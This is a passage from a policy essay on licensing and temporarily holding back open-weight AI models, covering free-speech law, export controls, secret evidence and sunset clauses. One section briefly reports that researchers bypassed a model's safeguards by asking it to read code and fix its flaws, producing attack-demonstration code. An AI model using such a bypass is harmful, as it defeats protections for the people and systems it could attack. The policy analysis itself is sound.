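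The interval in the second row reflects only random variation across the 100 runs. Officials also have to judge how closely a simulated network with no active defenders resembles a real hospital's network. The notice should include the testers' opinion on that, even if it is only "we don't know".

The competition estimate will be rough, and a hold can be justified even if it leaves $30 million with closed developers. But if the company that asked for the hold also gains most from it, readers can see that and examine the evidence more closely.

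American courts already use agencies' reasons this way. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the federal road-safety agency's decision to drop a requirement for automatic seatbelts or airbags, because officials hadn't explained why they didn't require airbags instead. In 2019 it rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because internal records showed that the stated reason didn't match how officials had reached the decision.

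The agency should also have to give written reasons when it approves a model that has crossed the threshold. If only holds required them, a busy official would find it easier to approve everything, and companies that want a weak rule would get one without any change to the statute. But detailed notices harm start-ups by revealing unreleased products to their competitors, so the agency could leave out prices and launch plans until the hold ends.

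### Procedures for licensing speech

The Supreme Court has had to decide how far officials may go in making people ask permission before they publish. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one in Baltimore without doing so, and the state convicted him, although it agreed that the board would have licensed the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Court reversed the conviction and set three conditions for such a scheme:

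- The censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court.
- The court must decide promptly.

Maryland's law required the exhibitor to bring the lawsuit. In the one reported case that gave the timing, the exhibitor waited four months for a first ruling and six for the final one.

If these conditions applied to weights, the first would make uncertainty about a test result count against the agency. With a threshold of a one-fifth success rate, the agency could hold back the model that succeeded in 31 of 100 runs but not one that succeeded in 25, because a model whose true rate is below one-fifth could plausibly succeed 25 times by chance.

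The time limit is harder to meet. In 1971 the Court upheld customs seizures of allegedly obscene photographs only by interpreting the law to require officials to start proceedings within 14 days and finish them within 60. A four-month test would exceed those limits. An agency could start testing while the developer is still training the model, so that the agency has most of the results by the time the developer asks to publish.

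Extending a hold after an inconclusive test may be justified for the gravest harms, but it also conflicts with the agency's burden of proof. Congress could narrow what the agency must prove, for instance by requiring it to show only that its tests could not rule out meaningful help to a novice making a pathogen. Nobody knows whether a court would accept this standard.

### Whether weights are speech

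A developer can claim these safeguards only if the First Amendment covers weights, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it does. The closest case concerned Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that source code was expression and that the licensing scheme lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. Officials could pass an application to the president, who had no deadline, and courts couldn't review a refusal. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final ruling.

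The panel left open the status of object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, treats weights as closer to object code than to source code. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a limit on transmitting dangerous weights targets what the weights do, since weights generally express nothing.

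Opponents base their case on what a language model is made of and what it produces. One essay, also in Lawfare, treats these models as "pure speech" that deserves strict scrutiny, the most demanding test courts use. The government would have to show that a rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that otherwise the government would decide what an AI may tell people.

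Legal protection for a model's output as speech doesn't automatically extend to its weights. But the U.S. Supreme Court has struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, so burdens on the means of expression can count as burdens on speech. Restricting one set of weights is a lighter burden than taxing every newspaper's ink, because people who can't get those weights can usually use others.

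The argument that regulators are targeting a model's function looks stronger when the threshold is narrow. A test of whether a model can take over a hospital network has little to do with anyone's opinions. If an agency could hold back models for changing "societal norms", it would be judging ideas, and a developer would have a much stronger case against the rule. A narrow threshold, which also limits capture, would therefore help the rule survive in court.

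In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) thinks courts would probably not protect weights as such, but advises legislators to assume strong protection anyway. Mark proposes a licensing scheme with clear standards, quick decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose team supervised the project, calls the analysis a starting point because constitutional law is outside that team's expertise.

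Mark also notes that due process protects a developer only once it has a legal interest in its model. A statute should therefore specify when that interest begins. If a developer has no right to publish until the agency approves, it may have little basis for a due process claim if the agency never does.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) also argues that any system for licensing model weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems right even for a drafter who finds the speech argument weak. Unnecessary protections would slow the agency somewhat, but if Congress left out protections that proved necessary, a court could strike down the licensing scheme just when the government needs it. Until then, officials would have been free to favour a friendly company.

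### Why export controls are a poor instrument

Before issuing a major rule, most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act by publishing a draft, taking comments and responding to the important ones. Courts can set aside a decision that an agency has not reasonably explained. But U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts the functions that officials carry out under the export-control statute from the act's sections on rulemaking and court review, with two exceptions for hearings on penalties.

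The Freedom of Information Act isn't on the list of exempted sections, but another provision keeps licensing information confidential unless the commerce secretary finds that releasing it would serve the national interest. A competitor, journalist or hospital usually couldn't learn what a developer had asked for or why officials refused.

A company can still argue in court that the government violated the Constitution or acted outside its powers. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let the company respond, even though no court could review the president's final judgement about security. This gives a developer some protection, though much less than ordinary judicial review.

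Officials can explain their decisions voluntarily, as the Commerce Department did when it published lengthy reasons for the AI Diffusion Rule, its short-lived 2025 licensing scheme for closed weights. But an agency is least likely to volunteer its reasons when they are weak, which is when a small developer needs them most.

Ordinary review doesn't guarantee a win for the developer either. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, the company was able to challenge the Pentagon's reasons. Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label* reports that in July a California judge seemed to doubt that the label was based on a credible threat rather than retaliation for criticism. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington accepted the security grounds for excluding the company's models, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's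 Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Judges often defer to agencies on security, so the statute should specify what the agency has to prove.

### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's two newest models show how little the government has to publish when it uses export law. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards. It released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected defenders. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either one.

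In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick cited the Commerce Department's power over emerging technologies and a rule on foreign military intelligence. He feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could get the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report also carried by The Straits Times, found that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The licence requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He offered no evidence for the harm he feared, and the public learned of his reasons only because reporters obtained copies of the letter.

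Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, describes the government's evidence as verbal. The company understood that officials had learned Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It called for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the episode ended, gives the fullest account. Amazon researchers had used the technique to find several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic then tested other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was testing its own defence, but if that result is right, the order failed the marginal-risk test, and officials might have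 discovered this before sending the letter if they had needed to write down the comparison.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites public reports that an American company had raised the matter with senior officials. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and has since published a leading open-weight model of its own. This doesn't show that anyone wanted to hurt Anthropic. The consultation entry matters because the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Without published evidence, outsiders could suspect that a rival or a grudge had influenced the decision, and officials who had acted honestly had no good way to prove it.

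On 26 June the department let a set of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether, after 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter, that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models.

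No court ruled on any of this, so the legal questions are still open. Legion, a legal-technology company with Canadian engineers, sued on 23 June and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It dropped the case after the department withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Mayer Brown's lawyers note that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export.

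An open-weight developer would have had a harder time negotiating. Anthropic could offer a better filter on a service it controlled, but an open-weight developer has nothing comparable to offer because users can remove any filter it ships. A similar letter could arrive the day before an American company planned to publish. The company could argue, following Stout, that the regulations don't cover freely published software, but a court probably wouldn't rule on that before the launch date.

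Mayer Brown suggests a better use of the same powers. Once the department knows which technical features worry it, it could publish a control in a temporary category that the export regulations already provide. All developers would then face the same test, and open developers could check before release whether they met it.

### Informal pressure

A duty to justify orders gives officials a reason to make requests instead. During the same weeks, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Because OpenAI had agreed to a request, there was no order or legal ground for anyone to challenge.

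Large closed developers can tolerate such requests, since the vetted partners still pay them in the meantime. An open developer can't publish weights to a small group, so the same request amounts to an indefinite hold. Refusing may be unwise for a start-up that needs chips, visas or federal contracts from the same government.

Officials can also drive users away from an open model without asking its developer for anything. If an agency warns hospitals that a named model is unsafe, many will remove the model that week. Courts often decline to review a warning because it isn't a final decision, and the developer may never see the test behind it. But a prompt warning can save lives when a model is dangerous, and it restricts less than a ban, so drafters shouldn't slow warnings down.

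The First Amendment limits some of this. In 1963 the Supreme Court stopped a Rhode Island commission from sending distributors lists of "objectionable" books, followed by visits from the police. In 2024 it confirmed that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing someone else's speech. But in another case that year, people who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their social-media posts lost because they couldn't tie the removals to the officials they had sued. A developer whose customers quietly leave would have the same difficulty tying their departure to particular officials.

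In November 2026, three people told Reuters that the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed another indirect method, which was to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Officials saw the plan as a way to discourage reliance on these models without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the plan had much support or would go through formal rulemaking.

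The people who described the disclosure plan to Reuters presented it as a way to discourage use, though disclosure also has a legitimate purpose if customers want to know who built the system that handles their complaints. Airbnb runs Qwen partly because it is cheaper than OpenAI's or Anthropic's services. If companies switched to those services out of embarrassment, the policy would benefit the leading closed developers about as much as a restriction would. In a formal rulemaking, Airbnb could submit its costs, security researchers could explain whether the label helped customers judge risk, and officials would have to respond to both. The Treasury would have no such obligation if it relied on phone calls and hints of future sanctions.

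A statute could apply the same duty to informal pressure without banning officials from talking to developers. An official who asks a developer to delay or limit a release would have to put the request in writing and log it in a public register within, say, ten days. The request would lapse after 30 days unless the agency turned it into a formal hold with full reasons. The agency could issue a warning about a named model at once, but it would have to give the developer the test results within a week and publish the developer's reply alongside the warning. An official who only passes on information, such as a newly discovered flaw, wouldn't have to register anything. Some officials would phrase their requests as information, so the law should also let developers disclose any contact they believe was pressure.

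### Reasons that are dangerous to publish

Officials will sometimes have a good reason to withhold evidence. A transcript of a model breaking into a hospital network also shows readers how to do it. A record of how a model helped a novice past a hard step in growing a virus is more dangerous to publish, because no software update can fix people's vulnerability to the virus.

The agency's easiest option is to publish a redacted summary that gives the number of runs and successes, the attacker's assumed budget and the reference model, but leaves out the prompts, tools and targets. It could include nearly everything in the last column of the earlier table. Anthropic described the disputed Fable 5 technique in one sentence on the day of the order, so officials could have published at least that much. But readers of a summary can't tell whether the missing pages would change their minds, and officials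 may hide what is embarrassing along with what is dangerous. Even a summary can help attackers, since a mention of infusion pumps would lead them to look at those devices.

Reviewers with security clearance can check evidence that the public can't see. British courts use "special advocates", lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party, but who generally can't discuss it with that party. A model's developer needs more than that, because its own engineers are often the only people who would notice that testers had set the model up wrongly. A cleared engineer from the developer should therefore see the test set-up for its own model, while independent reviewers see everything. The reviewers could then publish a short opinion on whether the public summary is fair.

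Few people have security clearance and also understand virology or exploits, and many of those who do work for defence contractors or leading AI companies. The agency should disclose each reviewer's employer and exclude anyone who works for a competitor of the developer under review. Even then, it may end up with the same few reviewers each time.

The third method is to publish everything later. Security researchers already do this with software flaws. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the company fixes it in time, users get 30 more days to install the fix. An agency could set a similar date for evidence about hacking and let the independent reviewers extend it if hospitals are still exposed. Delay works less well for biology, where the instructions may be as dangerous in ten years as they are now.

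Secrecy also loses its purpose once the information is public. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information. An agency should likewise have to release evidence it has withheld once a downloadable model can produce the same information.

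When the risk is hacking, the agency can publish a summary of its reasons on the day of the hold, have security-cleared reviewers check it within two weeks, and release the rest after users have installed the fixes. For biological risks it may never be able to release the rest, so the reviewers' independence matters more. In both cases, courts should disregard any evidence that neither the developer nor an independent reviewer has seen, because otherwise an official could hide a weak case by classifying it.

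## Setting end dates

The letter that restricted Anthropic's two models in June applied "until further notice", so the company had no date to plan around and officials never had to justify extending the restriction. An end date solves these problems only if the drafter specifies what expires. A "temporary restriction" could mean a short hold on each model, a threshold that expires, or a law that expires, and a legislature can easily provide one of these and forget the others.

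### Three clocks

For each date, the drafter has to decide what happens if nobody acts, and who has to act to change that outcome. The lengths below are only examples.

| | Hold on one model | Threshold | Whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to six months | Two years | Four years |
| If nobody acts | The developer may publish | The agency can't base new holds on it, but still uses it to choose models for testing | The agency can't order new holds, but developers still submit models for testing |
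| Who must act to change that | The agency, by a written order with reasons | The agency, by a public rulemaking | The legislature, by passing a new law |

The agency has the test results, so it should have to act if it wants a hold to continue. If holds lasted until officials lifted them, an official could extend one by doing nothing.

It is harder to notice when a threshold goes out of date. A pass mark based on how easily models broke into hospital networks in 2027 may make little sense in 2029 if hospitals have better defences or attackers have better tools. But if testing ended when a threshold expired, officials would stop finding out which new models were dangerous. Continued testing takes developers some time and money, but it burdens them much less than losing the right to publish.

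### When every hold ends on time

A law that delays each open-weight release by six months stays in force indefinitely unless the law itself has an end date. Suppose open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, roughly what Epoch AI estimated in May, and closed developers release a better model every six months. Without a restriction, an open developer matches January's closed model in May, and its model is as good as anything on sale for two months, until the next closed model comes out in July.

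Now suppose an agency holds every new open model for six months.

| Closed model released | Equal open model ready | Open model published | Newest closed model by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | May 2027 | November 2027 | July 2027 |
| July 2027 | November 2027 | May 2028 | January 2028 |
| January 2028 | May 2028 | November 2028 | July 2028 |

The agency lifts every hold on the promised day, yet open models remain ten months behind from the first year through the tenth and never match the best closed model. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so the extra six months of delay widens the gap by about 7 points, nearly doubling the eight-point gap measured in May. The 15-point rate is a rough average because progress comes in jumps, and at a steady rate a four-month lag would have produced a gap of five points rather than eight.

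The calculation assumes that no foreign developer outside the rule publishes an equal model first. If one does, a comparison clause ends the hold early. The calculation also assumes that a hold only delays open developers. They often build on each other's published models, so a hold on one model could slow work on the next and push the lag past ten months.

One partial remedy is to count the hold from the date the capability first appears in a closed model. If a closed model had the capability in January and an open model matched it in May, a six-month hold would end in July instead of November, and the open model would lag by six months instead of ten. The closed developer shouldn't get to choose the starting date, because it could make its rival wait longer by disclosing the capability late. The count could start at the closed model's release, or at the first test that found the capability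 if that was earlier.

The agency could also hold only models that reach a new level of danger. If one generation in four does, a six-month hold adds an average of one and a half months per generation, or about 2 index points.

### Ending a hold when a defence is ready

A hold tied to a single capability can end when defences against that capability are in place. Suppose tests show that a model can exploit 40 known flaws in hospital software. The order would list the flaws, name the companies that must fix them, and specify how officials will measure progress, for instance by checking whether 90% of a sample of hospitals have installed the fixes. The hold would end when that target is met or after six months, whichever comes first.

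An end date also prevents most repeat holds. Once a hold ends, the next open model with the same ability needs no hold, because hospitals have installed the fixes and the public can already download an equally capable model. The agency could order another hold only for a new ability. If every generation of models brought a new ability, open developers would still end up permanently behind, but officials would have to show a separate danger each time.

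Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, distinguish standard sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date, from conditional ones, which depend on an evaluation. A hold on a model's release needs both a set end date and an evaluation. Without the end date, hospitals that can't afford the upgrade could keep a start-up's model off the market for years.

Some companies that must write the fixes also sell or host closed AI models. If Microsoft's patch would end a hold on a competitor's model, Microsoft gains a little by patching slowly, even if nobody there intends it. The order could treat a flaw as fixed once the software's maker has had 90 days to patch it, whether or not the patch is out. That would leave some hospitals exposed, but Microsoft's customers would have good reason to complain about the delay.

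For some dangers, no defence could be completed in six months. A legislature that wants to withhold a model until a vaccine factory is built is in effect considering a ban, and it should vote on one openly instead of leaving an agency to extend a short hold repeatedly.

### What happens when laws expire

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) makes the best-known case for giving whole laws an end date. A temporary law can have the same contents as a permanent one, but it lapses if the legislature does nothing. Because passing any law is so hard, this difference matters a great deal. Alexander Hamilton made an early version of the argument in the Federalist Papers, where he defended the two-year limit on army funding partly because it would force Congress to debate the army again in public.

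Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks. Legislators know little at first, so they are likely to make mistakes, and people tend to overestimate a danger they have just seen on the news. Legislators often can't resist the pressure to act, and shouldn't always try, but they can make the law temporary.

Gersen's third reason bears directly on capture. Companies know more than legislators do, but when a company has to come back for a renewal, legislators can penalize it for having misled them. If a closed developer warns in 2027 that open models will shut down hospitals within a year, legislators can check in 2031 whether that happened. This works only if someone remembers the warning, so the agency should keep a public file of the forecasts companies submitted when arguing for or against the rule, and compare them with events before each renewal.

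An end date doesn't guarantee that anyone will use what they have learned. Congress renewed a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers, and at one point made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it hardly affected hiring. Congress let a tax break for employers' group legal plans lapse in 1992. Gersen concludes that neither automatic renewal nor automatic expiry is the norm.

Temporary laws can also produce misleading evidence, because people may wait for them to end. Under a one-year release restriction, several open developers might postpone their strongest models. Officials would see few holds and few complaints, and might conclude that the restriction had done almost no harm.

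Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that sunsets do more harm than good in most cases, largely because of how Congress has used them in tax law. In the early 1990s, fewer than two dozen tax provisions were due to expire. A 2010 congressional list had 251, including 69 due to expire that year. Most were small benefits for particular industries, known as "extenders" because Congress kept extending them.

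Legislators can threaten to let a law expire more credibly than they can threaten to repeal it, because expiry takes no vote and repeal takes both chambers and the president. Industries respond with campaign contributions and lobbyists. Kysar quotes a lobbyist who said that with temporary provisions "you always have someone who will help pay the mortgage". A member of Congress, asked why the temporary tax provisions known as extenders weren't permanent, replied, "I'd lose all my friends!" In 2010 President Obama proposed making the research tax credit permanent after nearly thirty years of renewals, and Senate Republicans wrote back asking for another extension.

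Gersen doubts that sunset clauses increase total lobbying spending. A company will pay less for a law that may last only two years, and the lower price may let smaller groups compete. The price matters because a start-up could probably afford one fight over open weights through a trade association but would find five in ten years much harder, while OpenAI or Nvidia could fund all five.

The tax extenders are an imperfect guide to a release restriction, because few people organise against a small tax credit. Closed developers would face opposition from chip makers, venture funds and open developers at every renewal. That makes quiet, automatic renewal less likely, though it also gives legislators two sets of donors, and so a reason to keep the question open.

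Kysar's presumption against sunsets is weaker for emergencies and experiments, and a release restriction would be partly both, so Kysar and Gersen are closer on this kind of law than on taxes. Kysar does dispute Gersen's point about overreaction, arguing that people often underreact to new dangers as well, because they dismiss evidence against what they already believe and dislike giving something up now to avoid a loss later.

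A sunset can also make a permanent policy look temporary. Underhill and Ayres describe how expiry dates in the 2017 tax law cut its projected cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, while watchdogs said Congress would probably renew the cuts. In 2025 Congress made most of the expiring individual cuts permanent. A legislator who wants a lasting restriction on open weights could win votes the same way, by calling it a trial.

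Adding a sunset clause may do less to win support for a law than people assume. Underhill and Ayres asked 1,639 American adults to rate proposed laws on drug overdoses or Medicaid, with and without a sunset clause. The clause didn't raise support overall. It made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but didn't make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Legislators might respond differently.

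Broader evidence comes from the American states, where sunset clauses have been common since the 1970s. *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) analysed these clauses using data that covers 1963 to 2022, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*. Clauses that end a whole agency produced the most consistent gains, although their size varied widely between states. Clauses that end particular rules helped only when legislators seriously reviewed the rules and let them lapse by default. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a summary of the findings, Quandt writes that without a believable threat the dates become "symbolic deadlines". Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, which promotes the research.

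A believable threat of expiry also gives legislators influence over the agency all year round. *Sunset Legislation in the States*, a study for the Mercatus Center, describes sunset reviews as a bargaining tool that legislatures use to influence what an agency works on. A company that can't persuade the agency to delay a rival's model could try persuading a committee chair to ask the agency for the delay.

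### Surveillance powers and chemical plants

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, with help from phone and internet companies. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The expiry date gave critics a regular hearing, and at each renewal a group from both parties pushed for more privacy protection, such as requiring a warrant before officials read Americans' messages collected under the program.

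In this case the government is the main lobby for renewal. According to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), officials say more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the surveillance programme. An agency that can hold AI models back will probably want to keep that power too, so someone outside the agency should write the assessment legislators read before a renewal.

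In 2026 Congress passed a series of short extensions to Section 702 of FISA, which then lapsed at the end of 12 June. The dispute over warrants was only part of the reason. Grayer, Kim and DeChalus report in *FISA* (2026) that the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee told CNN the parties had been "on the cusp" of an extension until President Trump chose an acting intelligence chief with no evident national security experience. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) reports that the House rejected an extension by 198 votes to 218. A release restriction with an end date could also lapse because of an unrelated dispute.

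Surveillance continued after the lapse because the law lets collection run until the court's yearly approval of the programme expires. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day. Even so, Grayer and colleagues report that carriers warned they couldn't be expected to bear the legal liability after the lapse. A release restriction should therefore state plainly whether existing holds survive a lapse, and that developers can't be liable for obeying those that do.

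The chemical-facility security programme fared worse. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security used it to make plants with dangerous chemicals guard against theft and attack, and to check workers against a terrorist watchlist. It covered about 3,200 high-risk sites. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the programme lapsed on 28 July. Two years later Congress still hadn't restored it.

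The chemical industry's main trade associations wanted the programme renewed, probably because they worried about attacks, though companies that had already paid for fences and cameras also had little to gain from letting rivals skip them. Industry support for renewal therefore doesn't prove that a rule shields incumbents from competition. Nor does a lapse prove that the rule had been doing so, since this programme ended even though almost everyone in Congress favoured it.

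### Powers to change a threshold

A legislature can order a review of a threshold instead of letting it expire. Unlike a sunset, the review may produce only a report, without forcing a decision about whether to keep the threshold.

The EU's 10^25 threshold stays in place unless the European Commission uses its power to change it. Maldonado notes that the AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission would make the change through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. The Commission's power lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the governments oppose it.

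California's legislature can ignore the yearly recommendations it gets under SB 53. If it did so for four years while the compute needed for a given ability halved each year, a developer could reach that ability with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixteenth of the state's threshold.

The vetoed SB 1047 fell between the two. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that from January 2027 a state agency could have set new compute figures, and the old ones would have stayed in force until it did. Only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost test.

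The European arrangement can respond within months, but it gives companies a single office to lobby. California's arrangement is slower and more public, and a company that likes the current threshold only has to keep a bill off the agenda. Neither default is good enough for a rule that blocks publication, because an outdated pass mark could hold back harmless models for years without any official deciding that it should.

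Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They wrote that SB 1047's final draft had no updating mechanism except for inflation, although the bill's text gave the agency power over the compute figures. They list three obstacles: companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will stretch its powers, and agencies may lack the expertise. They suggest reviews on fixed dates, a named body with enough staff, and a clause stating the updates' purpose.

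A release restriction could go further and set numerical limits on what the agency can change. For example, the agency might be free to move the pass mark anywhere between one-tenth and one-third of test attacks, but need a new law to go outside that range. Changes shouldn't apply to a model already in testing.

Arnold and Bernardo would also generally exempt open models until somebody shows that the models materially increase a specific risk, that milder measures wouldn't be enough, and that the restriction is narrow. That is a sensible standard for making a threshold stricter. Loosening a threshold should also require published evidence, because nobody can recall the models released as a result.

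### Conditions for renewal

A clause on extending a hold might read:

> The agency may extend a hold once, by no more than half its original length, and only if it first publishes:
> (a) tests from the previous 60 days showing that the model still exceeds the threshold and that no downloadable model performs as well;
> (b) a report from the competition authority on which companies would gain or lose from the extension; and
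> (c) the unfinished steps in the named defence, with a date for each.

The tests have to be recent because somebody may have published an equally capable model since the hold began. The competition report should identify who asked for the extension and whether any open developer has cancelled a release or shut down. Critics can use the list of unfinished steps to check whether three more months would achieve anything.

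The cap matters because extensions add to the permanent lag. If the agency extended every six-month hold to nine months, open models in the earlier example would trail by 13 months, and the added gap would grow from about 7 points to 11.

Similar conditions could apply to the threshold. After two years, the agency could renew it for one more year based on new test results. The agency would then have to write a replacement from scratch.

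The legislature could plan to enact the rule as a whole for four years, then two, then one. This would require two renewals in seven years, compared with six under annual renewal, so there would be fewer rounds of lobbying. Each term would be shorter than the last because supporters would have had longer to gather evidence. But no legislature can bind its successors to such a plan. A later Congress could pass a ten-year extension without any report, and Kysar's account of the budget process describes many rules that Congress made for itself and then avoided. The firmest limits are therefore those on the agency, because a court can enforce them.

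In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposes that inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, routinely check whether major regulations delivered their promised benefits, starting with a pilot study. Inspectors general could write the report that goes to Congress. But their independence isn't guaranteed. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025, so Congress might prefer its own auditors at the Government Accountability Office.

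### When a needed rule lapses

Opponents of a rule with an end date only have to prevent a vote to renew it. Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years in 1994, and the ban expired in September 2004, weeks before a presidential election, after lobbying by the National Rifle Association. Open developers and chip makers could likewise block the renewal of a release restriction that was working well. This would be corrosive capture, in which industry influence weakens regulation, and an end date makes it easier.

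Neglect is at least as likely. Gersen cites a 1992 study in which 56% of congressional committee chairs said expiring laws significantly constrained their agendas, so a release restriction would have to compete with many other expiring laws for committees' time.

A gap in release restrictions does more harm than a gap in most other regulation. Inspectors can return to a chemical plant once Congress renews their programme, but a dangerous model published during a two-month gap stays public. Developers would know the end date in advance and could have models ready to release.

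Whether a restriction is renewed, and on what terms, depends partly on what the law reverts to when it expires. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends less on the temporary policy than on whether key legislators can accept the permanent law that would apply without it. If the whole system would expire, legislators worried about safety might accept almost any renewal text, including one with a clause that a leading firm had written for itself. If testing and reporting would continue, they could refuse a bad text and negotiate for a few more weeks.

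The drafter can also make an accidental lapse less likely by letting holds already in force run to their own end dates, setting the expiry date early in an odd-numbered year, well away from an election, and guaranteeing a renewal vote that one senator can't block. Good timing alone wouldn't have saved the chemical programme, which expired in an odd-numbered year despite overwhelming support in the House.

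The remaining risk can justify different end dates for different harms. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that Congress misses the deadline and leaves a gap of several months, and a one-in-ten chance that, during such a gap, a developer publishes a dangerous model the rule would have stopped. The end date then creates a 2% chance of an irreversible release. That risk is probably acceptable for models that help ransomware gangs, because the end date makes legislators reconsider a rule that also protects incumbents. It may be too high for models that could help someone start a pandemic, so the power to hold those models could reasonably last ten years instead of four, with the same limits on each individual hold.

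## Whether a temporary restriction leaves leading firms with a lasting advantage

Even a temporary restriction that ends on time gives closed developers some months without a cheaper competitor. Its drafters need a rough estimate of how much those developers gain in that time and how much of the gain lasts after the open-weight model is released.

### What a hold is worth while it lasts

Suppose a closed developer earns $1 billion a month from customers who could use an equally good open-weight model instead, and would lose 20% of that revenue if somebody published one. A six-month hold then preserves

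$1 billion × 20% × 6 months = $1.2 billion.

All three figures are illustrative, and halving any of them halves the result. The company knows its revenue and the law fixes the length of the hold, but nobody has measured the share that an equally capable open model would take. Reasonable guesses range from 2% to 40%, so this assumption adds the most uncertainty to the result.

A foreign release shortens both the leading firm's advantage and the safety window. If a foreign laboratory publishes an equally capable model one month into the hold, customers can switch to it.

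| Share of revenue the leader would lose | No equal foreign model for six months | Equal foreign model after one month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $120 million | $20 million |
| 20% | $1.2 billion | $200 million |
| 40% | $2.4 billion | $400 million |

The safety gain and the leader's gain both last only until an equal model appears, so keeping foreign models out would lengthen both.

The $1.2 billion is also a revenue figure. If serving customers takes half of each dollar, it is worth $600 million in profit, because the company no longer pays to serve customers who leave. But the company might instead have kept everyone by cutting its prices by a fifth. It would then have lost the full $1.2 billion in profit. Its market share would have stayed the same, so a regulator watching only market share would see no effect.

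Leading firms don't all appear to want a temporary hold. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta led an open letter, published by Microsoft (2026), which warned that relying on a few closed models weakens competition. OpenAI signed within days and Anthropic didn't, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. OpenAI's signature is weak evidence because signing takes little effort, though a hold would also bind OpenAI when it publishes weights of its own. Anthropic's absence is also weak evidence, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

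### What customers pay and use

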